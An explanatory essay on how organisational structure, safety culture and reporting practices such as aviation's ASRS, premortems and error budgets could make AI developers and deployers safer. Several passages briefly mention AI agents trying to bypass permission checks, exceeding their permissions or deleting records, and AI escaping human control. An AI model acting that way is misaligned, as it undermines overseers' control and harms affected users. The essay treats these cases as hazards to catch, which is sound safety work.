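# Whether organisational design and culture can make institutions that rely on AI safer and more adaptive

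## What organisational design and culture are, and how they bear on the risks of AI

Organisational design is how an institution deliberately arranges its tasks, reporting lines and decision-making powers. Organisational culture is what its members have come to believe and do routinely. Safety researchers have studied both for decades in nuclear plants, airlines and space programmes, because people inside those organisations often knew of a danger well before a disaster but did not or could not act on it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply that lesson to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that high scores on measures such as AUC, a common score for a model's accuracy, do not make a system safe once the model operates among people, incentives and other machines.

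Suppose two hospitals that differ only in organisational design and culture use the same AI tool to rank arriving emergency patients by urgency. After a software update, the tool starts to place elderly patients with vague symptoms too far down the list, and in each hospital a nurse on the night shift notices. In the first hospital, a named doctor is responsible for the tool, the nurse has that doctor's number, and the shift leader may switch the tool off. Within half an hour the staff are ranking patients by hand, and in the morning they report the fault to the vendor. In the second hospital, the only number on the wall belongs to an IT helpdesk, which logs the nurse's call as a user error. Only a committee that meets once a month can suspend the tool, and management has promised the board shorter waiting times because of it. The nurse quietly corrects the ranking for the patients in sight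 and goes home, and nobody tells the next shift about the fault.

### Structure and decision rights

The two hospitals differ largely in their organisational structure, which is the formal division of tasks, reporting lines and decision rights. A decision right is the power to approve, refuse, stop or restart something. Different people can hold these powers. For example, a hospital might let any shift leader stop the triage tool but only a senior doctor restart it. A centralised organisation keeps its decision rights at the top, and decentralisation moves them to lower levels or local units.

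Official guidance on AI already recommends some of this. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of the US standards agency's voluntary risk framework, recommends that organisations document roles and lines of communication, have executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and set up ways of identifying incidents and sharing information. Further NIST guidance, which the privacy group EPIC summarises in *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, calls for protocols for deciding when to bypass or deactivate a system. This guidance is deliberately general, so each organisation must still decide who has the authority to shut a system down at any given time.

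### Culture, safety culture and psychological safety

Many safety researchers use Edgar Schein's account of culture. His *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, defines culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group has worked out while coping with its problems. These assumptions have worked well enough that members consider them valid and teach them to newcomers.

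Schein (2010), in *The Three Levels of Culture*, divides culture into levels by how visible they are to an observer. Artefacts, such as offices, dress, rituals and organisation charts, are the most visible. Stated values are what members say they believe. Underlying assumptions are beliefs so settled that nobody thinks to debate them, and for Schein these are the essence of a culture. They begin as proposals, as when a manager suggests more advertising because sales are falling. If sales recover, and the same thing happens several times, people forget that the idea was ever open to question.

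The values an organisation professes can differ from the assumptions its members act on. Schein's example is Hewlett-Packard, which professed teamwork while engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead. In another of his examples, a subordinate knows that the boss's plan will fail but keeps quiet, because correcting a superior is unthinkable, and later blames bad luck when the boss asks what went wrong. A hospital ward that works this way can put up a "speak up" poster and redraw its reporting lines and still have staff who keep quiet, since an organisation chart is itself only an artefact. The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024) quotes Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe on this point in a review of US aviation: "Artifacts are the easiest to change, assumptions the hardest."

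The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident and defined it five years later in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). The definition covers the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals that give safety issues the attention they deserve as an overriding priority. It includes many structural features, such as clear reporting lines, an independent internal safety unit that reports to senior management, and a policy that puts safety above production schedules when they conflict. The group expected every operator to reply "But this is what we do already", so it attached a long list of questions for self-examination.

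In a narrower sense, safety culture is the shared beliefs and habits that determine how much weight safety gets against other goals. This sense is more useful for comparing institutions because it separates culture from structure. The National Academies take a similar view and acknowledge that safety is never the only goal, since an airline could be completely safe only by not flying.

Researchers usually study safety culture by measuring safety climate, which is what employees say in surveys about the priority of safety at work. *Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* dates the concept to 1980, and *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Performance in Intensive Care Units* traces it to a study of Israeli manufacturing by the psychologist Dov Zohar. Surveys are cheap but capture only the surface of a culture. When the US Federal Aviation Administration surveyed its own aviation safety office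 in 2023, officials concluded that employees felt free to speak up without fear of retribution. But the National Academies report that only 37% of staff replied, compared with 70% or more in similar surveys at the US nuclear regulator. The respondents matched the workforce in their mix of managers and front-line staff, but it is harder to know whether they were as willing to speak up as their colleagues, since people who fear doing so may also skip the survey.

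Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members can admit mistakes and raise concerns without punishment. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) studied 51 teams in a manufacturing company and found that teams with more psychological safety showed more learning behaviour, which accounted for the link between psychological safety and performance. A team's confidence in its own ability was not associated with learning behaviour once Edmondson controlled for psychological safety. These are correlations from one company, and the outcome was team performance rather than accidents. Psychological safety also differs from safety climate, since staff on a ward may all agree that patients' safety comes first and still be afraid to contradict the consultant.

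There is little published evidence on any of this for AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) refers auditors to a safety-engineering scale that runs from "pathological" cultures of blame and denial to "generative" ones, and urges them to check whether a company looks for hidden faults before they cause incidents, not only whether it has written policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 developers' safety frameworks, and 8 of them scored 10% or lower on risk culture. Anthropic and xAI scored 50%, Anthropic for promising mandatory security training and xAI for saying that it might survey its employees. In Schein's terms, these grades concern stated values, so a low score could mean that a company is careless or only that its document says little about culture.

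### Leadership styles

Leaders shape culture, and researchers mostly compare them using questionnaires built around a few named styles. Transactional leaders work by exchange, setting goals, rewarding people who meet them and stepping in when performance slips. Transformational leaders set out a vision and inspire people to pursue it beyond their own self-interest. Empowering leaders share power and give people more autonomy in their work. *Participative Leadership* distinguishes empowering leadership from participation, in which subordinates have a voice in decisions but the leader still makes them.

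Studies define leadership styles differently. *Do Chameleons Lead Better?* counts hands-off leaders, who leave followers to manage alone, as a type of transactional leader. *Leadership as a determinant of need fulfillment* divides transactional leadership by whether the leader monitors actively or waits for trouble, and describes "conceptual slipperiness" across the field. Two studies of "transactional leadership" may therefore have measured slightly different things.

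A leadership style also does not determine how staff treat safety. A transactional hospital chief who pays bonuses for short waiting times will encourage different behaviour on the night shift from one who rewards fault reports, and a transformational chief can inspire staff to make the emergency department as safe as possible or to automate as much of it as possible. Empowering leadership resembles decentralisation but is more fragile. A shift leader whose boss encourages initiative may lose that freedom when the boss leaves, whereas a written right to switch off the tool lasts until somebody repeals it.

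### Safety and adaptiveness

Safety engineers distinguish between losses, which are the harms an organisation has resolved to avoid, and hazards, which are the conditions that can lead to those harms. Kroll and colleagues rely on this distinction throughout. An organisation is safe to the extent that it keeps losses rare and limited, which in practice means finding and removing hazards early. In the invented hospital, the hazard exists from the moment of the update, even if no patient is harmed for weeks. A clean accident record is therefore weak evidence of safety, particularly for a technology that its users have had for only a year or two.

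Adaptiveness is how quickly and how well an organisation notices change or error and corrects its course. It often makes the organisation safer, as it does for the hospital that reverts to manual ranking in half an hour. James Reason, an influential accident theorist, made adaptiveness part of his account of safety culture. As the National Academies set it out, the account has four parts: people report problems, managers do not punish honest mistakes, the organisation is flexible enough to change its procedures, and it learns. An organisation may be stronger in some of these than in others. In the aviation office's survey, reporting looked strong, but officials saw room for improvement in sharing lessons and doubted how much flexibility an agency bound by statute could have.

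Speed can also work against safety. A hospital that installs every update on the day it arrives gets any faults as early as the improvements. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a proposal for governing diagnostic AI in hospitals, holds that a new software version, a new device or a shift in the patient population may invalidate earlier checks and should trigger a fresh assessment. During that assessment, patients who would benefit from the better version have to wait. The second hospital's monthly committee may be a cautious way to approve updates, but it is poorly suited to stopping a faulty tool. An organisation can take its time over updates and still stop a faulty tool quickly, provided it gives the two decisions to different people.

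### Developers and deployers

A developer builds AI models, and a deployer, such as a hospital or a benefits agency, uses AI in its own work. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act makes nearly the same distinction. It defines a "provider" as one that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything but private purposes. One company can be both, as when a developer uses AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and limited supervision) to work on its own code.

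Developers and deployers have different information and powers. A developer can retrain the model or withdraw it everywhere, but it never sees the patients. The hospital sees them and can switch off its own copy, but may not know what the update changed. So the nurse's warning has to pass from one organisation to another as well as up a hierarchy.

European law will eventually require part of that process. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance classes tools that prioritise emergency-department patients without making a clinical assessment as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. If deployers have reason to think that a system presents a risk, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. These duties do not apply yet, because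 an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. An annotated edition of *Article 26* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for tools of this kind. Even then, the duties will fall on the hospital as a body, so whether it "has reason to think" that a system presents a risk will depend on whether a night nurse's observation reaches someone who can act for the hospital.

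Medical writers have made the local requirements more concrete. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, recommends that oversight staff have both the authority and the technical means to deactivate a system. *NAVIGATE-AI Nursing Framework* calls for clear procedures by which nurses can report a suspected malfunction, override the tool and escalate without fear for their careers. Neither work tested whether hospitals that follow these recommendations harm fewer patients, but the recommendations do address an existing confusion. Clinicians interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* did not know whether the clinician, the hospital, the developer or the regulator would answer for harm from an AI-influenced decision. Kroll and colleagues predict that when a medical chatbot recommends the wrong drug, the blame will fall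 on the nurse whose job it had become to catch the error.

### How organisation produces AI risk

Organisational design and culture add to the risks of AI in three main ways: warnings do not reach the people who could act on them, nobody has the authority to halt work, and people are rewarded for releasing systems.

Organisations can disregard warnings close to where they arise. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test showing that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings, then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. Kroll and colleagues' example closest to AI is Meta, where an executive named her conference room "Only Good News". Frances Haugen, a former employee, testified that the company systematically ignored its own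 researchers' findings on how Instagram's engagement algorithm affected teenage girls.

An organisation can receive a warning and still not act on it. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, engineers repeatedly warned that cold weather raised the risk of failure, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from determining the decision. The organisation had grown used to flying with a known defect. Kroll and colleagues conclude that letting people raise concerns does little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat such concerns as decisive. They see the same problem in AI development, where safety reviewers lack veto power. Appointing an official critic does not solve it, since in experiments on team decisions a devil's advocate had limited effect when colleagues saw the dissent as a formality.

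Another problem is what people get paid and promoted for. Kroll and colleagues describe AI organisations whose targets reward releases, growth and scale, so people gain more from shipping a product than from fixing it. This is an example of production pressure, the push to deliver that comes from schedules, rivals or investors, and it is much older than AI. Under business pressure, Boeing suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem of its 737 MAX and told regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was evidence enough. The airliner differed from the tanker in ways that pilots never learned about, and fatal crashes followed. Incentives also contribute to the other two problems, since a manager with a launch date to meet has a reason not to hear bad news or give anyone a veto.

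Most of these cases come from outside AI, and Kroll and colleagues chose them because they ended badly, so they show how an organisation can cause harm but not how often organisations with the same faults avoid it. And not every AI failure begins with an ignored warning. One widely used American model predicted which patients needed extra care from the cost of their past care. Black patients' care had cost less for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers were worried about bias but did not see the problem with using cost as the measure, so they had no warning to pass on.

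People disagree about whether institutions can fix such faults deliberately. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents, hold that reliability can be designed, and they have drawn five working principles from these organisations. Sceptics reply that production pressure gradually weakens reforms from within, and the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that complex, tightly coupled systems will have "normal accidents" however careful their operators are. Advocates of decentralisation want to give authority to the people closest to the work, because they see errors first. Those who favour central control answer that only a strong centre can hold every unit to the same safety rule and halt a project that all the units want to continue.

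## The case that reliable operation can be designed

In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that would be expected to have serious accidents but rarely did. They accepted Perrow's argument that most complex, tightly coupled systems eventually fail badly, but thought there were a few exceptions, including air traffic control, the electricity grid run by Pacific Gas & Electric, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. They later added nuclear power plants. This work led to high-reliability theory, whose central claim is that such organisations owe their safety to habits and arrangements that others could copy.

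These organisations stay safe in different ways. Civil air traffic controllers keep a wide safety margin through fixed rules, such as five miles between aircraft, and they tend to stay in their jobs for years. An aircraft carrier's crew has no such margin, because it lands jets on a short, moving deck among fuelled aircraft and live weapons. Many of the sailors are about 20 years old, and almost the whole crew changes about every 40 months. Carriers were therefore the hardest test of the idea. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes two of them, based on long stays aboard.

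### What the Berkeley researchers saw on the carriers

An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but flight operations ran more like a flat one. Events on the deck moved too fast for anyone to ask permission, so even the lowest-ranking sailor there had the right and the duty to suspend flying if they saw a danger. Superiors might review and even criticise the decision afterwards, but they did not punish a sailor who stopped operations by mistake, and they often publicly congratulated one who was right. Rank still mattered elsewhere, such as in planning. Officers from different units argued out the next day's flying plan, and a superior settled it on the rare occasions when they could not agree.

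The same right could apply to some work at AI companies. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI were training a language model on human ratings when a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write the sexually explicit text that raters had scored lowest. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after the run had ended. They later wrote that a stop cord, like the one Toyota gives its assembly workers, would have let any of the raters halt the run.

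The carriers also relied on many people checking the same thing. For each landing, sailors set four engines that brake the cables on the deck, and the right setting depends on the aircraft's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people around the ship may listen as the crews call out the settings. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 of these landings on the USS Enterprise, requiring about a million settings, with no recorded case of a wrong setting that led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew members estimated that there had been six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in 20 years. However, crews did not record errors that somebody caught in time, so the figures do not show how often the checks were needed.

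Rochlin and colleagues came to see the constant turnover as a strength. Nearly everyone aboard was teaching one job while learning another, and newcomers questioned the usual way of doing things while long-serving petty officers defended it. The researchers thought people in a more settled workplace would have stopped paying attention. But the training required expensive time at sea. One carrier had its preparation cut by two weeks to save money and had to finish training during a difficult exercise, at visibly greater risk to people and equipment. The researchers also warned that the Navy's "can-do" spirit made it slow to admit that a ship was not ready.

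### Weick and Sutcliffe's five principles

Weick and Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected* (2007) turned observations like these into five principles for any organisation. Its first example is a controlled fire that a crew in New Mexico set in May 2000 to clear 300 acres of brush near Cerro Grande. The fire escaped, burned 48,000 acres and 235 homes, and did about $1 billion of damage. The book applies each principle in turn to show what a more reliable organisation would have done differently.

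Preoccupation with failure means treating every small lapse as a possible symptom of a larger problem. Organisations support this by reporting and investigating errors and near misses, including those that did no harm. In the two weeks before the Cerro Grande fire, four controlled fires had escaped nearby. On the night itself, the crew could not put out the inner edge of the first strip it burned, which suggested that the fire was more active than the plan assumed. Both signs were weak and drew only a weak response. An AI company that followed this principle would investigate an AI agent's attempt to get around a permission check even if the check had worked, because the next check might fail.

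The second principle, reluctance to simplify, concerns the labels and scores that organisations use to decide how worried to be. The head of the Cerro Grande crew, following a web page, rated the fire's difficulty on a scale of 1, 2 and 3. On the correct scale of 1, 3 and 5, the same judgements would have put the fire beyond what the crew leader was qualified to run. The crew had also completed the ratings weeks earlier and did not redo them on the day of the fire. The remedy is to have people with different backgrounds examine the same case, and to be suspicious when a new problem looks familiar. In an AI company, "passed the safety evaluation" is a label of this kind. Before relying on it, somebody should ask which version of the model was tested, what tools it had, and whether either has changed since.

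Sensitivity to operations means that managers know what is happening at the front line while there is still time to adjust. On the carriers, constant talk over several radio channels served this purpose. At Cerro Grande, the dispatch office refused to send a fresh crew until someone declared the fire out of control, but the people on the mountain wanted the crew to help keep it under control. Both sides thought they were following the policy. An AI company can make the same mistake if it releases emergency staff only after formally declaring an incident. To avoid this, managers could read samples of what deployed models are doing and let the engineer on call summon help on suspicion alone.

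An organisation committed to resilience accepts that some errors will get through and prepares to keep working when they do. Reliable organisations rehearse emergencies, train people to do each other's jobs and keep some capacity in reserve. The firefighters had no reserve, and by the time relief came, those who remained had been working for nearly 30 hours, although their normal limit was 16. An AI company could practise withdrawing a model, with an older version ready to replace it and a tested way to cancel an agent's passwords. It would also need rested staff to answer alarms, rather than people who had just worked through several nights to meet a launch date.

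Deference to expertise moves decisions to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. Weick and Sutcliffe's article "Managing the Unexpected" advises managers to hand over leadership during trouble and give the expert the power to act. The opposite happened at the Cerro Grande fire, where a temporary dispatcher was asked at three in the morning for more firefighters and waited for a supervisor who came in at seven. In an AI company, the expert may be the evaluator who found a dangerous behaviour in a model, and the principle would let that evaluator keep the model off the market until someone has explained the behaviour. But people can defer too much to experts. A renowned firefighter took charge at Cerro Grande the next morning, and the longer book, also called *Managing the Unexpected*, raises the possibility that others watched less closely because they assumed the firefighter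 would miss nothing. Safety reviewers could likewise check a model less carefully if a famous researcher has approved it.

### Reporting mistakes without punishment

The first principle depends on people reporting their own errors, which they have good reason to hide. American aviation found a way around this after TWA Flight 514 crashed on 1 December 1974. The crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Dulles Airport, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines' pilots, according to NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 to fill that gap.

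The system is a bargain between pilots and their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it, because NASA has no power to punish pilots. NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the terms. Someone who breaks a rule and reports it may still receive a formal finding of violation, but the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

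- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person was unfit for the job.
- The FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. They may phone the reporter for details. They then return the strip of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, remove any other identifying details, and destroy the original. If the report describes a continuing hazard, they alert whoever can fix it. NASA cannot order a repair, so it depends on persuasion. After one notice in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots could misread in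 bad weather.

The system began with about 400 reports a month and now usually gets more than 10,000. It has received over 2.3 million in total and issued more than 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. Reports that don't lead to an alert are still useful, since researchers can search the public database for patterns that no single pilot would see. NASA ASRS acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

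An AI version would need different terms. Pilots value the FAA's promise because the FAA could otherwise take away their licence. AI engineers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear their employer, so the employer would have to make the promise, and an outside body would need the power to enforce it. Anonymity would also be harder to protect. Thousands of pilots fly the same approach to the same airport, but only a few dozen people may know about a fault in a company's unreleased model, so their managers could guess who reported it.

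### Speaking up before and during the work

Airlines train crews to deal with mistakes during the flight, since a report filed afterwards can only help later flights. This training, called crew resource management, teaches a crew to use everything its members know. Reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) helped to shape it from about 1979. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, describe it as three lines of defence against error: crews try to avoid mistakes, to catch those they make before they matter, and to limit the damage from any they fail to catch.

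Much of the training concerns ordinary conversation. Before a landing, the captain explains the plan and says what would make the crew abandon it. Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF ALAR Briefing Note 2.2* (2000) explains that a crew that has not discussed breaking off a landing may lack the information to choose it. During the flight, crew members check one another's actions. Junior officers are expected to ask about instructions they do not understand, and to speak up and propose an alternative when they disagree. Because the airline has taught the captain to expect this, a challenge is less likely to sound like insubordination.

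Pilots did not welcome crew resource management training at first. United Airlines launched the first course in 1981. It was borrowed from corporate management seminars and included psychological tests and games unrelated to flying. Pilots called it charm school, according to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, and accepted later versions only slowly, as the courses began to deal with real flights and explain their purpose. The FAA's *Crew Resource Management Training* (2004) notes that US regulations now require airlines to provide this training to both pilots and flight attendants. An AI company that sent its engineers on a general course about candour could expect a similar reception to United's. A rehearsal of one of its own release meetings, in which a junior evaluator has to object to a launch, would be closer to what airlines do now.

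A premortem, a method devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, encourages the same candour at the planning stage. Klein has studied how fire commanders make decisions, and *Managing the Unexpected* cites his view that the best of them mentally rehearse possible attacks on a fire before choosing one. In a premortem, the leader tells the team to imagine that the project has gone ahead and failed disastrously. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down why. The leader then takes one reason from each person in turn until the lists run out, and the team changes the plan to deal with the most serious.

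The method is meant to avoid the weakness of the official critic. Everyone has to criticise the plan, so nobody looks disloyal for raising a doubt. Before releasing an AI agent, a company might ask its staff to suppose that in six months the agent has deleted a customer's records, and to explain how. This gives an engineer who knows that the monitoring software does not cover one group of customers an easy chance to mention it. The exercise cannot uncover a danger that none of the participants has thought of, and the leader can still ignore what they say.

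### An error budget as a rule for stopping

Some software companies have a rule that leaves the leader less freedom. It comes from site reliability engineering, an approach Google developed to keep large online services running. The engineers assume that any service will fail sometimes, and they decide in advance how much failure is acceptable, an amount called the error budget.

Suppose a company wants the service through which customers reach its AI model to be available 99.9% of the time over any 30 days. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the downtime budget is 0.1% of that, or 43.2 minutes. On day 3 a faulty release takes the service down for 25 minutes, which leaves 18.2 minutes. On day 12 another release takes it down for 20 minutes, which puts total downtime 1.8 minutes over the budget. The team stops releasing new features and works on reliability. The first failure drops out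 of the 30-day window on day 33, so the freeze lasts three weeks unless the service fails again. With a target of 99.99%, the budget would have been 4.32 minutes, and the first failure alone would have stopped releases.

The rule works best if everyone agrees to it before anything has gone wrong. On day 12 the product manager has a new feature waiting and knows exactly what three weeks of delay will cost. The reliability engineer can offer only a probability that the next release will fail too. If they negotiated then, the engineer would often lose. A month earlier neither of them knew whose project the rule would delay, so they could discuss how much failure customers would put up with. The agreement also binds the engineer, who has no grounds to block a release while there is budget left. Kroll and colleagues ask for this kind of advance agreement.

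Executives can still override the rule. Google's published example of an error-budget policy sensibly exempts urgent repairs and security fixes, and it refers disputes to the chief technology officer. A chief executive can also lift the freeze or loosen the target. Under the agreement, though, a named person has to make that decision, and everyone can see the number when they do. A company that wanted more protection could require the executive to record the reasons and send them to the board.

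Availability is also much easier to count than safety. A chatbot that promptly gives a user instructions for making a weapon uses none of its error budget, because it was available throughout. An error budget for safety would have to count failures such as confirmed cases of an agent exceeding its permissions. For the gravest harms, no amount of failure is acceptable, so the company would have to stop at a warning sign before the harm occurs.

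### Whether the lessons transfer to AI

Several writers on AI risk have taken up these ideas. In a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and two colleagues treat organisational failure as one of four main sources of danger, alongside malicious use, competitive racing and AI systems that escape human control. They argue that a careless organisation could cause a catastrophe even if it had no rivals and meant no harm. Their remedies include outside teams that attack a system to find its faults, internal auditors, a chief risk officer and staged release.

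Raymond Arnold, who writes about AI safety, is more concerned with whether a company could stop when it needed to. Arnold considers a plan popular with developers, in which each generation of AI helps make the next one safe. The plan works only if the company checks before every step whether the next model is safe to run, and is truly able to stop if it isn't. Arnold warns that the signs of danger may be subtle, and that people tend to overlook signs that would mean ending their project. A pause also leaves staff idle and worried about their jobs, which puts pressure on managers to end it. Researchers who disagree with the pause can take their knowledge to a less careful rival.

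Arnold therefore wants the leaders of AI companies to make this kind of organisational readiness one of their top three priorities, arguing that anything lower gets dropped. Arnold also thinks they should start early. One American hospital group reported taking about eight years to reduce its serious safety failures. Arnold was unsure whether to believe the result but still treated it as a hint of how long such a change might take. Some people in the field expect AI to match human abilities sooner than that. Arnold advises new companies to stay small until they have a culture worth expanding.

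David Manheim, a researcher on AI policy, agrees that AI needs a safety culture but doubts that it can be copied from other industries. Airlines and power stations maintain their safety habits through routines such as checklists and drills, and Manheim sees few dangers in AI development that such routines would address. Nuclear operators also broadly agree on what an accident is, whereas AI researchers disagree about which dangers are real. Pilots share the risk with their passengers, but the harm from an AI system may come years later and fall on strangers. AI companies also took their norms from universities, which prize openness, and from start-ups, which prize speed. Manheim proposes audits, deliberate attacks on systems and risk forecasts as partial substitutes for routine, but warns that audits achieve little in a company that does not already care about safety.

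The best reply is that Manheim compares a young industry with old ones at their most settled. Kroll and colleagues argue that existing safety science can be applied to AI. They point out that the conditions that precede disasters elsewhere, such as permanent rush and a refusal to hear bad news, are familiar to anyone who has worked in technology. They also suggest measures that do not require agreement about distant risks, including senior safety posts, rewards for habitual critics and a serious review after every near miss. The history of aircraft carriers supports them. When jets replaced propeller aircraft after 1946, the Navy had no manual for landing them on a ship, and Rochlin and colleagues report that crews worked out the procedures at sea and wrote little down. Companies that run AI agents all day for thousands of customers now have plenty of practice to learn from in the same way.

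That reply is stronger for running AI systems than for developing new ones. An aircraft carrier's crew repeats the same task thousands of times and knows within seconds whether it has failed. A team training a model more capable than any before it may do so a few times a year, and may not discover a failure for months. Reporting systems and the right to stop work would still help such a team, but it would have fewer failures to learn from, and the first serious one might be very harmful.

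A more basic doubt, which also applies outside AI, is that the Berkeley group chose organisations for their good safety records and then looked for what they had in common. Other organisations may have had the same habits and still suffered disasters, but this method would have missed them. Weick and Sutcliffe say they care more about the practices of reliable organisations than about their outcomes, which makes it harder to tell whether the practices cause the outcomes. Researchers have since run trials of some individual methods, such as training courses and checklists, but the theory is about whole organisations.

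The original studies covered particular units rather than whole organisations. *Organizing for Reliability* notes that these units, such as the flight deck, were not necessarily typical of the ship. The Enterprise had a spotless record on the landing cables but ran aground on a rock off San Diego in the same period. Rochlin and colleagues thought one cause might have been an exercise that combined two usually run separately. They also mention that the navigation bridge worked under more formal rules than the flight deck, and that Roberts believed the bridge would have benefited from giving junior sailors a similar right to call a halt.

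## The case that pressure and complexity defeat internal reform

The Berkeley researchers were looking for exceptions to a theory that Perrow developed after a single accident. On 28 March 1979, two cooling pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, probably because about a cup of leaking water had caused a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the pumps' valves closed two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have revealed this. As the reactor heated up, a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and stuck open. Its indicator light showed only that the command to close had been sent, so the operators thought the valve was shut. All four faults arose within 13 seconds, according to *Book Review*, a set of university course notes on Perrow's book.

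The operators then followed their training and made things worse. A gauge suggested that a tank was about to fill with water, which might have burst pipes, so they cut back the emergency water cooling the core. More than half of the core melted. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow notes that the operators could easily have handled any one of the four faults on its own, and that three of them had happened before. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived saw what the others had missed, and may have saved the rest of the core.

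### Complexity and tight coupling

Perrow attributes the accident to two properties of the plant. Interactive complexity means parts of a system can affect one another in ways its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means each step follows the last quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, because people can understand a failure even if they cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a substitute can replace an absent lecturer and a dean can reverse a mistaken decision.

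A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argues that small faults in such a system will eventually combine and defeat the safeguards, however hard everyone tries. He calls these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, although they may be very rare. An AI company could build this kind of system by letting hundreds of AI agents edit the same software and sending their changes to customers within minutes. Two changes that were harmless separately might interact badly, and both would reach customers before an engineer had worked out why.

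The two properties require conflicting organisational structures. Complex systems need decentralised control, because only the operators can make sense of an unexpected combination of faults. But tightly coupled systems need central control, because the response must be immediate and only the people at the top can see the whole system. Perrow thinks it "difficult, and perhaps impossible" to have both. He found that risky systems usually had too little local discretion, because designers and managers prefer to keep power at the top.

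Aircraft carriers seem to combine central and local control, since a captain commands the ship while any sailor on the deck can halt flying. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that the sailor's decision is simple and limited, since a sailor can abort a landing but cannot order one. They also argue that carriers are less tightly coupled than they look, because in peacetime a crew can usually delay or divert an aircraft. Local decisions that do more than stop the work are riskier. Before a ferry disaster at Zeebrugge, in Belgium, the people who decided on the ship's design, cargo, schedule and harbour did not know how their choices interacted.

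Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, recommends building systems from separate modules, so that a failure in one does not spread to the rest, and abandoning dangerous systems that nobody can divide this way. Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic. They say Perrow treats backup equipment as the only way to make a system safer, when engineers can also simplify the system or replace a hazardous material. But Perrow also wants simpler and more loosely coupled designs, so the two sides mainly disagree about what is achievable. Both acknowledge that complex, tightly coupled designs are popular because they are more efficient, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to keep them.

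Perrow has also had to allow for some resilience. Many computers failed to handle the year 2000 correctly, but the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. The theory also covers fewer disasters than its fame suggests. Perrow does not count Chernobyl, Fukushima or Challenger as normal accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes. Sceptics therefore also have to explain why organisations fail to prevent accidents they could prevent.

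### Safeguards that backfire and errors that nobody reports

The political scientist Scott Sagan studied accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system during the Cold War. High-reliability theorists recommend backups, learning from mistakes and a strong shared culture. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan argues that each of these can fail or even do harm.

Backups complicate a system and can hide a fault that affects all of them at once. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues also describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each of them. An AI company that uses one model to check another's work could have a similar problem if both models learned from the same data and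 share a blind spot.

Organisations may add backups for reasons that have little to do with safety. Leaders need to be seen to act after an accident, and extra layers bring some departments more staff and money. After 11 September 2001, Sagan applied this argument to the rush to hire more guards for American nuclear sites, in an article that Stanford University summarises in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. More guards might make each one less watchful, or make managers feel safe enough to take new risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security force and found support for two of Sagan's three ways extra guards could reduce security. But Bunn points out in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that the argument shows only that managers should think carefully about numbers, not that extra guards are useless.

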